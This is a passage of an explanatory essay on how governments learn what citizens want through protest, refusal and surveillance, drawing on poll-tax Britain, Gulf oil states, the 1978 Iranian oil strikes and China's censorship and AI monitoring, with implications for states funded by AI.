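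The economist Marco Battaglini used a model to study when a crowd can inform a policymaker. In a simplified version with invented numbers, a minister will repeal a tax only if at least 80% sure that it does harm, while citizens want it repealed if harm is more likely than not. Each citizen has private evidence that is right 60% of the time and loses nothing by marching. The minister assumes that people march only if their evidence suggests harm.

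One marcher can change the outcome only when the crowd is one person short of convincing the minister. In that situation, even citizens whose own evidence favours the tax would put the chance of harm at 64% or more, so they would want repeal and march. Everyone then marches whatever their evidence, so the minister can learn nothing from the size of the crowd. In this example, the minister can learn from the crowd only if each person's evidence is right more than two thirds of the time.

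By this standard, poll tax protesters were well informed, because they could compare the new bill with the old one. Ministers also had tables of winners and losers, but they did not know how many of the losers would refuse to pay.

### When refusal tells a voting country something new

A general election covers every issue at once. The Conservatives won again in April 1992, a year after promising to drop the tax, so the result showed little about what people had thought of it. A poll or a Swiss-style referendum can cover a single policy, but neither measures what people will do once the policy is in force.

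Refusal therefore adds most to what polls show when a policy depends on the cooperation of people who dislike it. Pollsters could have asked people in 1989 whether they would pay, but many would not have admitted to planning an offence, and others would not have known until they saw what their neighbours did. Protest can also reveal the grievances of a small group, such as the minorities in Gillion's research, whose views barely affect a national percentage. Governments learn much less from protest about how many people dislike a policy. Even a crowd of 200,000 was only about half of 1% of those liable for the tax in England and Wales, and polls had already put disapproval at 76%.

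The method of collection also mattered. If employers had deducted the charge from wages, the polls and by-elections might have been just as bad, but far fewer people could have refused to pay. Ministers would still have known the tax was unpopular, but they could have kept it more easily.

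## Oil states: governments that need little from their citizens

Nobody in Kuwait could have organised a nonpayment campaign like the one against the British poll tax, because Kuwait collects no income tax from its citizens and employs many of them. Oil states are the closest existing parallel to a state funded by AI profits, and the intelligence curse argument is modelled on them. Their history gives some idea of what noncooperation can achieve when a government needs little from its citizens.

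### Living on rent

Economists call income "rent" when it comes from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from work or risk-taking. Hossein Mahdavy applied the idea to whole states in 1970, with Iran as his main example. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, defines a rentier economy as one in which rent predominates and a substantial part of it comes from abroad. The foreign origin matters because domestic rent is paid out of the country's own production and so requires a strong productive sector, whereas foreign rent can support a country without one. In a rentier state, only a few people produce the wealth, and the government is its main recipient.

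The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition closely. By Beblawi's figures, at most 2% to 3% of the labour force produced and distributed the oil, which contributed 60% to 80% of GDP and more than 90% of government revenue. The governments shared the money with their citizens. In the early 1950s the ruler of Kuwait, Abdullah al-Salim, began buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value, and Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) later did the same. Most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. A foreigner who wanted to practise a trade needed a local sponsor, or *kafil*, who took a share of the proceeds. When Kuwait gave each citizen the right to buy shares in new companies, people who did not want the shares sold that right.

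Beblawi argues that people who pay virtually no taxes are "far less demanding" about political participation. He does not test this claim but relies mainly on the history of Western parliaments, which won power by bargaining over taxes. If he is right, a rentier state has less need to respond to its citizens and hears less from them. A tax office knows each year how many people have paid, and a jump in non-payment is a warning, as it was in Britain in 1990. A government that mostly hands out money has no comparable figure, because hardly anyone refuses the money.

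### Why oil makes a free press less useful to a dictator

A dictator who censors the press loses an easy way to find out which officials are lazy or corrupt. *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (Egorov, Guriev and Sonin, 2009) models the trade-off this creates. The dictator cannot watch every official, but if newspapers can report on them, the dictator can reward good work and punish bad, and the economy produces more. The same newspapers also make the government's failings common knowledge among citizens, so a revolt becomes easier to organise. A dictator with oil gains relatively little from better officials, because bad administration harms farms and factories but has little effect on how much an oil well produces.

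In a simplified version with invented numbers, a free press raises the dictator's income from the ordinary economy from 80 to 100 but lowers the chance of keeping power from 98% to 90%. A dictator who loses power gets nothing.

| | Free press | Censored press |
|---|---|---|
| Income from the ordinary economy | 100 | 80 |
| Chance of keeping power | 90% | 98% |
| Expected income without oil | 90 | 78 |
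| Expected income with 200 from oil | 270 | 274 |

The dictator does better with a free press when there is no oil income, but better with censorship when oil income is 200. The switch comes at 145. A free press adds 20 to the dictator's income in both cases, but it also raises the risk of a revolt, which threatens three times as much money when oil income is 200. A dictator who censors for this reason chooses to give up the information a free press provides.

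Egorov and colleagues tested the prediction by comparing each country with itself in different years, so permanent differences between countries, such as religion or colonial history, could not produce the result. They found that media were less free in oil-rich economies, even after accounting for economic development, country size and government size. The effect was especially strong in non-democratic regimes, which fits the model, since voters and courts in a democracy can defend a free press whether or not the government finds it useful.

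### Do taxes make people watch the government?

Beblawi's claim about taxes is hard to test by comparing countries, because those with and without oil differ in many other ways. Several researchers have instead run experiments within a single country.

*Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler, 2013) describes an experiment with 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district rich in oil and gas, in the three months before a 2010 local election. One group paid a simulated tax to the district and heard how much of its revenue came from taxes. The other group paid nothing and heard how much came from windfalls, such as natural resources and transfers from the central government. Willingness to monitor the budget was five percentage points higher in the tax group, and people in that group were six points more likely to use a postcard to tell the district head they were dissatisfied. They were no more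 likely to take part in politics overall.

Paler also gave some people in both groups new information about how the district spent its money. This raised by 44 percentage points the share who thought the government was performing worse than they had believed, with a similar effect in both groups. The bad news prompted at least as much action among people who had paid nothing as among those who had paid. Windfalls seem to have made people less inclined to look for bad news, but no more tolerant of it once they had it. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse* reports that a later check using Paler's data and code reproduced seven of eight claims.

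Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors from door to door to register owners and ask for the tax, and it chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods they would visit first. Owners in the other neighbourhoods were supposed to pay at the tax ministry. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%.

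It also raised the share of people who attended a public meeting with officials or submitted a written evaluation of the government by about five percentage points, or 31%, which implies a rise from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income in travel and lost time, so it was a costly signal. The effect appeared on average eight months after the collectors' visits and showed no sign of fading.

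Within the taxed neighbourhoods, people on the register were more likely to take part, but those who had paid were no more likely to do so than those who had not. In most comments at the meetings, residents demanded better services or a greater say in exchange for paying in future. One resident complained that the government did nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that people were mainly bargaining, but some who came had already paid and had nothing left to withhold that year. Some people may also have decided that a government able to send collectors to every house was worth talking to.

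In experiments in Ghana and Uganda, however, citizens demanded as much accountability for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes. *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) describes identical experiments on representative samples in the two countries. Roughly half of the participants were willing to sign petitions and donate money to scrutinise public spending, according to *Taxation without representation?* by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues. In a similar experiment with more than 500 members of parliament, reported by de la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues in *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), the politicians expected no more pressure from citizens over taxes than over oil or aid.

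The results from Kananga can be reconciled with those from Ghana and Uganda because the experiments tested different things. In Ghana and Uganda the researchers varied where people thought public money came from, which gave people nothing new to bargain with. In Kananga the government asked people for money, and they could refuse. Taxes may therefore matter more because people can refuse to pay them than because people care more about money that used to be theirs. None of these experiments shows whether governments then behaved better.

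Whether people feel that public money is theirs still makes a difference. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) reports laboratory games in which a "leader" divided a common fund and a "citizen" could pay to punish an unfair division. Citizens who felt the fund belonged to them punished more. When simple prompts told people that part of the oil or aid money was theirs, they felt more ownership and became as demanding about it as about taxes. A national survey in Uganda gave similar results. Leaders can also discourage this feeling. Uganda's president, Yoweri Museveni, has called the country's reserves "my oil".

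A government that does need taxes can make them harder to notice. *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) argues that taxes hidden in prices, such as VAT, may provoke much less pressure than direct taxes. After oil prices fell, Saudi Arabia and the UAE each introduced a 5% VAT in 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled its rate in 2020. Neither government offered its citizens an elected legislature in return. Shoppers pay VAT a little at a time and cannot refuse it without giving up the purchase, so it provides neither the yearly warning nor the bargaining power that Kananga's property tax did.

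### How Gulf rulers hear from citizens

Gulf rulers do find out what citizens want. Many hold a *majlis*, an open audience to which people bring requests and complaints. These requests are mostly sincere, like the letters that Bulgarians and East Germans wrote to their governments, but few people would use a majlis to say that the ruler should have less power. Universities and others also run opinion surveys, and Qatar University has had a survey institute since 2008, but these surveys rarely ask whether people would prefer a different ruler.

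Citizens have used petitions to make bolder demands, and rulers have responded in different ways. In 1992, after petitions from clerics and liberals, King Fahd of Saudi Arabia issued a basic law and created an appointed consultative council. In 2003 Crown Prince Abdullah received reformers who had petitioned for elections, but in 2004 the police arrested about a dozen leading reformers. In March 2011 more than 130 Emiratis asked for a fully elected council with power to make laws, and within weeks the authorities had detained five activists. A ruler who imprisons signatories will receive fewer petitions and may wrongly conclude that citizens are content.

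When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the richest Gulf governments spent heavily. Saudi Arabia announced programmes worth roughly $130 billion, which included housing and 60,000 jobs in the interior ministry. Its senior clerics declared demonstrations un-Islamic, and police filled the streets on the day activists had chosen for a protest. Oman promised 50,000 jobs after unrest in the port of Sohar. These governments did not depend on taxes, and most had seen only small protests. But the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had just fallen, and fear of revolt was enough to make the Gulf governments respond, mostly with money rather than political rights.

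Money did not always prevent protest. Kuwait gave every citizen 1,000 dinars and more than a year of free basic food, officially to mark national anniversaries. That November, demonstrators angry about alleged corruption stormed the parliament building, and the prime minister resigned. Like the people in Ghana and Uganda, Kuwaitis evidently cared what happened to public money that had not come from their taxes.

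Bahrain has much less oil than its neighbours. Its king promised each family 1,000 dinars days before protests began on 14 February 2011. Crowds occupied the Pearl Roundabout in the capital, and the trade unions called general strikes. On 14 March Saudi and Emirati forces crossed into Bahrain, and the government then cleared the roundabout. Employers dismissed thousands of workers, many for being absent during the strikes. Bahrain's rulers needed their citizens' work, but they could do without it for a few weeks because other countries sent security forces to help them.

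### Workers whom the government can deport

Most workers in the Gulf are foreigners. In Qatar and the UAE, citizens make up only about a tenth of the population. Without foreign workers, construction would stop and few hotels or hospitals could open, so these countries depend on labour as much as any industrial economy does. But they can replace any individual worker. When thousands of employees of the construction company Arabtec struck over pay in the UAE in May 2013, the authorities deported at least dozens of them. In Doha in August 2022, a few months before Qatar hosted the football World Cup, workers blocked a road over unpaid wages, in some cases months overdue. The government deported some of the protesters and promised to ensure that the workers received what the company owed them.

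The Qatari government accepted that the complaint was justified but still punished the workers who made it. Other workers could reasonably conclude that it was safer to wait for their money. Gulf governments have since tried to learn of unpaid wages without relying on protest. The UAE introduced a Wages Protection System in 2009, and Qatar followed in 2015. Employers must pay through banks or other approved channels, so the labour ministry can see when a company is late, even if nobody dares to report it. The system records only what it was designed to measure, so the ministry cannot use it to learn that a wage is too low or a dormitory too hot.

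### The Iranian oil strikes of 1978

In 1978, eight years after Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state, its oil workers helped bring down the shah, Mohammad Reza Pahlavi. Demonstrations against him had grown through the year. Refinery workers struck in September, and by late October the strike had spread to most of the oil industry, which employed some 37,000 people in a country of about 36 million. The strikers demanded an end to martial law and the release of political prisoners, as well as higher pay. Output fell from nearly six million barrels a day to well under two million.

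Oil then sold for about $13 a barrel, so losing four million barrels a day cost more than $50 million a day, or about $1,400 per striker. No strike by Iranian shopkeepers or civil servants could have cost the state so much per person. On 6 November the shah said on television that he had heard the voice of the people's revolution, and he appointed a military government the same day. Troops occupied the oil installations and many workers returned, but in December they struck again. Exports stopped, people queued for fuel, and on 16 January 1979 the shah left the country.

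The oil strikes were only one cause of the shah's fall. Millions marched, bazaars and government offices closed, and soldiers deserted. The shah also could not buy off his subjects as Kuwait could. *A Cyclical Rentier State* notes that Iran's oil revenue per head is far lower than in any other Persian Gulf country, and that its rentier effects are presumably strong only during booms. But the state's income still depended on a small group of skilled workers whom soldiers could guard but not easily replace. Saudi Arabia had seen the same danger earlier and banned strikes in 1956, after stoppages among its own oil workers. A government with a concentrated source of wealth needs little from most of its people, but the few who produce that wealth can hold a great deal of power.

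### Is oil to blame?

Researchers disagree about whether oil keeps dictators in power. Oil states are less democratic on average, but Haber and Menaldo argue in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that this comparison is misleading because countries with and without oil also differ in lasting ways that nobody has measured. Saudi Arabia, for example, might be a monarchy today even without oil. In an earlier version (2009), they followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on natural resources was not associated with a loss of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

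Andersen and Ross (2012) reexamined the same data, which begin in 1800, in *The Big Oil Change*. The published version concludes that Haber and Menaldo may be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has markedly hindered democracy since about 1980. It attributes the change to ownership, since foreign companies took much of the profit from oil until governments in developing countries gained control of it in the 1970s. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013), a review of the research, finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. This claim is narrower than the original one and better supported. It also fits what happened in 2011, when the rulers of the richest Gulf states all stayed in power.

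Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already a democracy with universal suffrage and a capable civil service when companies found large oil deposits there in 1969. It went on taxing its citizens heavily and put much of the oil money into a state fund, of which governments spend only a small share each year. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive an oil boom, and the weaker effect of oil on press freedom in democracies supports this. But most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, and the state needs their labour and their taxes, so Norway is weak evidence for what would happen in a democracy where machines do most of the work.

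The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of what Kulveit and colleagues say about gradual disempowerment, but in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* he doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial. He alludes to Mitt Romney's remarks about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax but could still vote. In his view, ordinary people have some influence because they can strike, rebel or vote, and because the system needs them to do the work.

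The Gulf example supports his view of taxation, since citizens who pay very little still received billions in 2011. It fits less well with his emphasis on work. Migrants do most of the work and have almost no say, while citizens, whose work matters less, get the houses and the jobs. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse together and the government cannot quickly replace them. Citizens also have a right to stay in the country, which migrants lack, so a ruler has to live with their discontent.

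### How far the parallel with AI holds

In a state funded by AI, as in an oil state, a few people and machines could produce most of the revenue. The government would have less reason to tolerate newspapers and less to lose from a tax revolt, and it could respond to unrest by handing out money. Citizens would probably still care how the government spent its revenue, as Kuwaitis and Ugandans do, but they would have less labor and tax to withhold.

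Governments that own oil fields collect the profits directly, whereas profits from AI go first to companies. If Andersen and Ross are right that oil became a problem when governments captured the profits, AI's effect on governments depends largely on who collects the money from it. A government that relied on taxes from a handful of AI companies would have to listen to those companies, which could threaten to move or to withhold their services. Countries without such companies might lose income tax as machines replaced their workers, and have no windfall to distribute.

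Beblawi's definition also assumes that rent comes from abroad, because a country cannot live on domestic rent without productive people at home. AI could remove that condition by doing the productive work itself. Oil revenue pays for a state, but even the richest Gulf rulers need people to staff the police, courts and ministries. Saudi Arabia created 60,000 interior ministry jobs in 2011 partly because it had to pay for the loyalty of its police. Machines that did police work would not need to be paid for their loyalty, so a state that relied on AI could depend on its people even less than an oil state does.

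The engineers and electricians who keep data centres running might at first have the kind of power that Iranian oil workers had in 1978, but they would keep it only as long as nobody else could do their work. A strike at one data centre might also achieve less than a strike at an oil field, because a company can serve customers from data centres in several countries.

AI could also change some dictators' reasons for tolerating newspapers. Oil makes the performance of officials less important to a dictator, whereas AI could report on officials directly or do their work. In the invented example, a dictator without oil gains 20 from the better administration that a free press brings. If software could provide a little under 12 of that 20 without newspapers, and the dictator could trust whoever ran it, the dictator would do better to censor the press even without oil.

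## China: tolerated protest, censored speech and machine monitoring

The Chinese government depends on its people's work and taxes much more than the Gulf monarchies depend on theirs, and it has built one of the world's largest surveillance systems. Yet protest is common in China. The Ministry of Public Security counted 87,000 "public order disturbances" in 2005, about 240 a day, and then stopped publishing these figures. The Communist Party stayed firmly in power, and the protests may even have helped it.

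### Why a dictatorship might allow strikes

*Regularizing Rioting* (Lorentzen, 2013) argues that protest may rise in a dictatorship because the government tolerates it to collect information, though observers often read the rise as a sign that the regime is in trouble. China's leaders struggle to find out which groups are dangerously angry and which local officials are dishonest. They can learn both from a strike over unpaid wages. Small protests about money are also fairly safe, because the government can settle each one separately. A demand for free elections is harder to buy off, and strikers in the next town may share it.

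A simplified version of the argument, with invented numbers, shows when a government gains by tolerating protest. The government rules over many factories and cannot tell which workforces are angry. Each angry factory it neglects costs it 100 in later unrest, and buying off a factory costs 20. If the government tolerates protest, only the angry factories protest, and it buys them off. Each protest costs another 10 in disruption. Toleration also costs 3 for every factory, angry or not, because protests may spread.

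| Share of factories that are angry | Ban protest and do nothing | Tolerate protest and buy off protesters | Buy off everyone | Share that protest under the cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3.6 | 20 | 0% |
| 30% | 30 | 12 | 20 | 30% |
| 70% | 70 | 24 | 20 | 0% |

If very few factories have angry workers, looking for them is not worth the risk. If most do, the government saves money by raising everyone's pay. When the share is between about 4% and 57%, its cheapest policy is to let angry workers identify themselves by protesting. Lorentzen's main result is similar in that protest should be most frequent where discontent is intermediate. So an outsider who sees protests die away cannot tell from that alone whether people have become happier or much angrier.

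A government learns who is aggrieved from tolerating protest only while protest is risky enough to deter contented workers but not angry ones. Chinese officials have often paid strikers what they were owed and then detained the organisers, which keeps the risk moderate. This may be deliberate, as in Lorentzen's model, but a government without enough police to stop 87,000 disturbances would have acted much the same way.

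### Complaints and the officials who answer them

Chinese citizens can also write to the government or visit its complaints offices. In the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations interview, Dimitrov said complaints are a substitute for protest, so when people complain more they protest less. Many scholars of China had treated the two as much the same thing. Xi Zhongxun, a senior party leader and the father of Xi Jinping, said that more complaints meant more people trusted the party, much as East European officials worried when complaints fell. By this measure China has reason to worry, since its complaint rate is the lowest among the communist states Dimitrov studied. In March 2023 the government placed its complaints bureau directly under the State Council, China's cabinet.

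The political scientists Jidong Chen, Jennifer Pan and Yiqing Xu tested what makes officials answer by posting requests for help with welfare benefits on the websites of 2,103 county governments, varying the wording at random. About a third of the counties replied to the plain version. Hinting that the writer might act together with others, or would report the county to higher officials, raised the reply rate by about eight to ten percentage points. Claiming to be a loyal, long-standing party member made no clear difference.

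A complaint is easy to send, so officials take it more seriously when something worse might follow, just as the Polish party had more reason to read its polls when a strike was possible. Still, most of the county governments that answered a threatening message would presumably have answered a polite one too. Greg Distelhorst and Yue Hou sent requests to the online mailboxes of Chinese mayors and found local officials about as responsive as their counterparts in democracies.

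In another experiment by Distelhorst and Hou, local officials were 33% less likely to help people with Muslim names than people whose names suggested no particular ethnicity. Dimitrov found that communist governments received few complaints from ethnic minorities and recruited few informants among them, and that they used repression and forced assimilation instead. These governments therefore had less information about minorities than about the citizens they treated less harshly.

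### What the censors left alone

A government can learn from public criticism while preventing citizens from using it to organise. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found evidence that Chinese censors were doing this. They collected more than 11 million social media posts from almost 1,400 websites and checked which ones later disappeared. Censors left much harsh criticism of officials online, but they deleted posts about protests and other gatherings, including posts that supported the government. King and colleagues then wrote and submitted posts to Chinese sites themselves and got similar results, so hidden differences between users' posts did not explain the pattern.

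*Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, a 2021 survey, describes how such censorship keeps the internet from becoming a tool for revolt while still letting the central government learn from it. Censors have already read a post when they delete it to hide it from other citizens.

Qin, Stromberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, found that censors left much more online than this account suggests. They studied 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, China's leading microblogging site, of which about 2.5 million discussed protests and 382,000 discussed riots or clashes with the authorities. Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Censors made 90% of their deletions within a day, and the company that collected the data downloaded the most popular users' posts at least daily, so it could have saved some posts before censors removed them.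 But it visited less popular users only every few days or once a week, so most of the posts it collected from them had probably survived censorship. Censors may have tried to delete everything about protests and missed a lot.

The surviving posts contained useful information. Qin and colleagues compared them with about 600 large protests, strikes and clashes that Radio Free Asia recorded between 2010 and 2012. The posts predicted these events a day ahead and corruption charges against senior officials a year ahead. Newspaper coverage predicted neither. This information came with a drawback for the government, because strikes and protests became more common as Weibo spread to new areas, although large violent conflicts did not.

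These posts date from an unusually open period. In September 2013 China's highest court decided that people could go to prison for posting a false rumour that others reposted 500 times, and police detained several well-known commentators the same year. This gave people who criticised the government in public good reason to stop, and reduced the information the government could get from their posts.

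### Blank paper and the end of zero-Covid

From early 2020 China tried to eliminate Covid by locking down buildings, districts and sometimes whole cities. A colour code on each person's phone determined whether they could travel or enter a shop. In June 2022 people who could not withdraw their savings from rural banks in Henan province planned to protest in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou. Officials there turned more than 1,300 depositors' codes red, which kept many of them at home. The city later punished five officials.

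A protest about frozen savings is the kind of narrow economic complaint that the central government in Lorentzen's account wants to hear, because it exposes bad local administration. In Henan, local officials could stop the protest with a tool Beijing had given them to control Covid. The central government still found out, because the depositors complained online and journalists wrote about them.

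On 24 November 2022 a fire in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people, and many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had trapped them. Over the next few days crowds gathered in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and on dozens of university campuses. Many people held up blank sheets of paper, which broke no rule about words, but everyone present knew what the sheets stood for and knew that the others did too. In Shanghai some of the crowd called on Xi Jinping to step down. On 7 December the government announced the largest relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began.

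The timing suggests that the protests mattered, since the relaxation came less than two weeks after they began and some cities eased their rules within days. European officials said Xi had told a visitor on 1 December that the protesters were mainly frustrated students, so the leadership knew about them.

But the policy was already failing. The government had shortened quarantines on 11 November, two weeks before the fire. By late November China was reporting a record of nearly 40,000 infections a day because the Omicron variant spread faster than officials could trace it. Mass testing was draining local budgets, and retail sales had fallen. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the protests as the result of accumulated grievances, but also says the government relaxed the policy at a time of economic and administrative strain.

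The protests probably affected the speed of the change more than its direction. A government choosing its own date would hardly have reopened in winter, when only about 40% of people over 80 had had a booster dose. Several outside estimates put deaths that winter at well over a million. But infections were spreading whatever ministers did, so they might have had to reopen by the new year even without the protests. Like the Polish strikes, the protests showed what people would no longer accept but offered no plan to replace it.

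Chinese officials treated the protesters much as they have treated strike leaders. The government gave the crowds most of what they had asked for, but police detained some protesters in the following weeks and censors removed discussion of the marches. Police also reportedly used phone data to identify people who had been there, although the monitoring system had not kept them from gathering.

### Fewer people counting

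Outsiders now find it harder to know how often protests happen. Lu Yuyu, a former migrant worker, and Li Tingyu, a translator, searched social media every day for reports of protests and published a running list. Police detained them in June 2016, and a court later sentenced Lu to four years in prison.

China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong organisation founded in 1994 by Han Dongfang, a leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, kept a map of strikes and workers' protests. It recorded 831 in 2022 and 1,509 in 2024, and it thought these were only a small fraction of the total. On 12 June 2025 it announced that it was dissolving. AP reported that the group blamed financial difficulties and debt, while Han told Taiwan's Central News Agency that the decision was his own (Radio Free Asia, *China labor rights group shuts down in latest setback for civil society*, 2025). The same day, Hong Kong's government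 announced a joint operation with Beijing's national security office in the city (Kern, *What happened to China Labour Bulletin?*). No public evidence connects the two events, though many other civil society groups in Hong Kong had closed or left since Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020 (Ohio State University, *China Labor Bulletin closes*, 2025).

Radio Free Asia, whose records Qin and colleagues had used, suspended its news service in October 2025 after the American government cut its funding. Freedom House, an American organisation, began a separate count of Chinese dissent in 2022.

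When an independent count ends, the leadership in Beijing still has police reports, but these pass through local officials whose careers suffer when their district is disorderly. False harvest figures reached Mao through officials with similar incentives. China Labour Bulletin's staff had no such careers to protect, so the central government could use their map to check what its own officials reported. The map also let workers see that people elsewhere had struck over the same grievances.

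### Can machines find what people hide?

If fewer people protest or complain openly, a government might look for discontent in other ways. Software can read billions of messages, recognise faces and track phones, and unlike officials, it has no career reason to distort what it reports. The historian Yuval Harari argued in 2018 that such software might turn dictatorships' concentration of information from a weakness into a strength.

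The political scientist Eddie Yang scored about 10 million Weibo posts with a model that a Chinese social media company used to judge how politically sensitive posts were, according to Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. Such censorship software learns from past examples of what to delete. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang reports that its accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises. He calls this the authoritarian data problem.

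An invented example shows how repression could weaken the software. A company trains a filter on a million posts. If people spoke freely, 20,000 of them might criticise the government in many different ways. If fear silences 99 critics in 100, the filter has only 200 critical posts to learn from, and these probably use milder or more coded language than an angry crowd would. Ten million posts would include 2,000 critical ones, but they would be just as unrepresentative. In a crisis, people stop being careful and write things that hardly appear in the training data.

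Yang found that adding more domestic data barely improved the software. According to Farrell, adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, which Chinese censors did not control, improved it significantly. Censors in Beijing would then depend on people outside China being free to speak. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment by the exiled Hong Kong activist Nathan Law, is more doubtful about this remedy. Law writes that foreign data are only partly useful because people on Weibo use different slang and codes from people on Twitter, and that studies have found these data do not make up for the bias in the domestic data.

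Law adds that Chinese platforms still employ people to judge ambiguous posts. He advises Chinese speakers abroad to write plainly on Western platforms, to give censors fewer coded phrases to learn from. His evidence for how well the censorship works is uneven, and he clearly wants it to fail, but Dimitrov found a similar need for people in a different branch of the state. According to Dimitrov, China had more secret police informants than East Germany, and it still needs them because the government often cannot tell from camera footage or messages whether someone intends to cause trouble.

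Yang circulated these results in 2023, and language models have since become much better at interpreting unfamiliar phrases. A current model could probably infer from context what a blank sheet of paper means. The gap Yang measured between the criticism people write and what the software recognises has probably narrowed, but no improvement in software will detect criticism that people never write down or say near a microphone.

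Chinese models may also be handicapped by rules that require companies to censor their models' output. In an interview in Truex, *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan described asking DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, about visiting the Great Wall. When the conversation touched on Mao, the whole chat vanished, including the information about tickets. Margaret Roberts said in the same interview that DeepSeek had refused or misread some questions about Chinese legal documents. A government could give its own analysts a version without these restrictions, but the model's training text would still be largely what censors had allowed online. An experiment in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) found that software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, associated words such as "democracy" with very different adjectives from software trained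 on Chinese Wikipedia.

Individual opponents are also hard for a government to identify because there are so few of them. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99% accurate in a population where one person in 10,000 is a real threat. If it scans a million people, it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 threats and wrongly flag about 10,000 other people, so fewer than one in 100 of the people it flags will be real threats. They conclude that no amount of computing power can change this.

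That goes too far, because greater accuracy would help. At 99.99% accuracy, about half of those flagged would be real threats. A second test of the 10,000 suspects, also 99% accurate, would do about as well if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. They may not be, since both systems would have learned from the same cautious population. A government that doesn't mind harassing 10,000 innocent people may act on the whole list, though Anastasopoulos and Lian expect this to create new grievances, as the arbitrary red health codes did.

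### Where monitoring works

The evidence is stronger that surveillance helps the Chinese state control people than that it helps the state understand them. According to ScienceBlog, the economist Martin Beraja and three colleagues found that areas of China with more unrest went on to buy more facial-recognition AI for their police. Like the study of Tea Party rallies, their research used differences in the weather. Fine weather normally brings out more protesters, but it had less effect where the authorities had already bought the technology. The companies that won these contracts went on to develop more new software, so the state's demand for control also helped build an industry.

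The measure of unrest came from news reports, so some of the decline could reflect less reporting. If the result is right, local governments noticed the protests and responded by making further ones less likely. The result does not show that they dealt with the grievances behind the protests.

The political scientist Xu Xu found a more worrying pattern by comparing Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance systems at different times. After introducing them, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government which cannot identify its opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content. Once it can identify them, it can arrest a few people and spend less on everyone else, so better information makes most citizens worse off.

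In the factory example, suppose monitoring software costs 2 per factory and finds every angry workforce, and arresting the organisers costs 5 at each angry factory. When 30% of factories are angry, monitoring costs the government 3.5 per factory, against 12 for tolerating protest. The angry workers, who used to receive 20, now receive nothing. But each angry factory the software misses costs the government 100 in later unrest, so tolerating protest is cheaper if the software misses more than about 30% of them.

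Yang's research matters for Xu's conclusion because a government that relies too much on the software may gain less than it expects if heavier repression makes the software miss more. But the counties Xu studied cut public goods while using technology from the 2000s and early 2010s, well before current AI, so even crude systems were evidently good enough for local officials to act on. The officials may have been wrong to trust these systems, but the people who lost services would have suffered much of the harm from that mistake.

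Surveillance did not prevent enormous protests in Iran. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that the government installed AI cameras to catch women without headscarves, and that millions of Iranians still took to the streets in January 2026. The government survived by shooting people, and may have killed more than 30,000. It did not need the cameras to work because it could rely on armed men willing to fire, including foreign militias.

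### Prevention makes the remaining protests harder to predict

*Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prevention, which stops a protest before it starts, from suppression, which breaks it up afterwards. In March 2011 the authorities in Zimbabwe heard of a planned opposition march, sent out riot police and arrested organisers, and no march took place. In August 2018 soldiers there suppressed protests by firing on crowds after a disputed election.

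In their model, organisers can plan a protest openly, which is easy, or secretly, which is harder but less likely to fail. The government watches for signs and blocks a protest whenever it seems likely enough to justify closing squares or cutting off phones, so predictable protests don't happen. As an invented example, a government might face 90 calm days, each with a 2% chance of protest, and 10 tense days, each with a 60% chance. If it does nothing, it should expect about eight protests, six of them on tense days. If it blocks protest on the tense days, it should expect about two, all on calm days.

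Andirin and colleagues used this to measure prevention in countries around the world, month by month, from 2010 to 2019. The risk-management company Crisis24 had sent its clients security alerts, some of which warned of protests in advance. Andirin and colleagues took the absence of advance warnings as a sign of prevention. Their index rose during most known cases of martial law or emergency rule, often even in months when some protest occurred. The measure is indirect, since a country where people have nothing to protest about will also produce few advance warnings.

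They also found that when the prices of exported commodities rose, governments prevented more protest but did not suppress more, so the extra money from oil or minerals paid for less visible forms of control. Foreign governments imposed sanctions after suppression but not after prevention, which gives rulers another reason to stop protests before they start.

A government that prevents protests can no longer check its forecasts of them. When police block a march that software predicted, nobody can know whether it would have happened, so the software may raise false alarms for years without anyone noticing. The protests that do occur are mostly ones the software missed. The posts that Qin and colleagues used to predict protests came from years when censors still left many of them online and many protests went ahead. If the government had acted on every such warning, organisers would have had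 good reason to stop posting.

### Models that have read the state's newspapers

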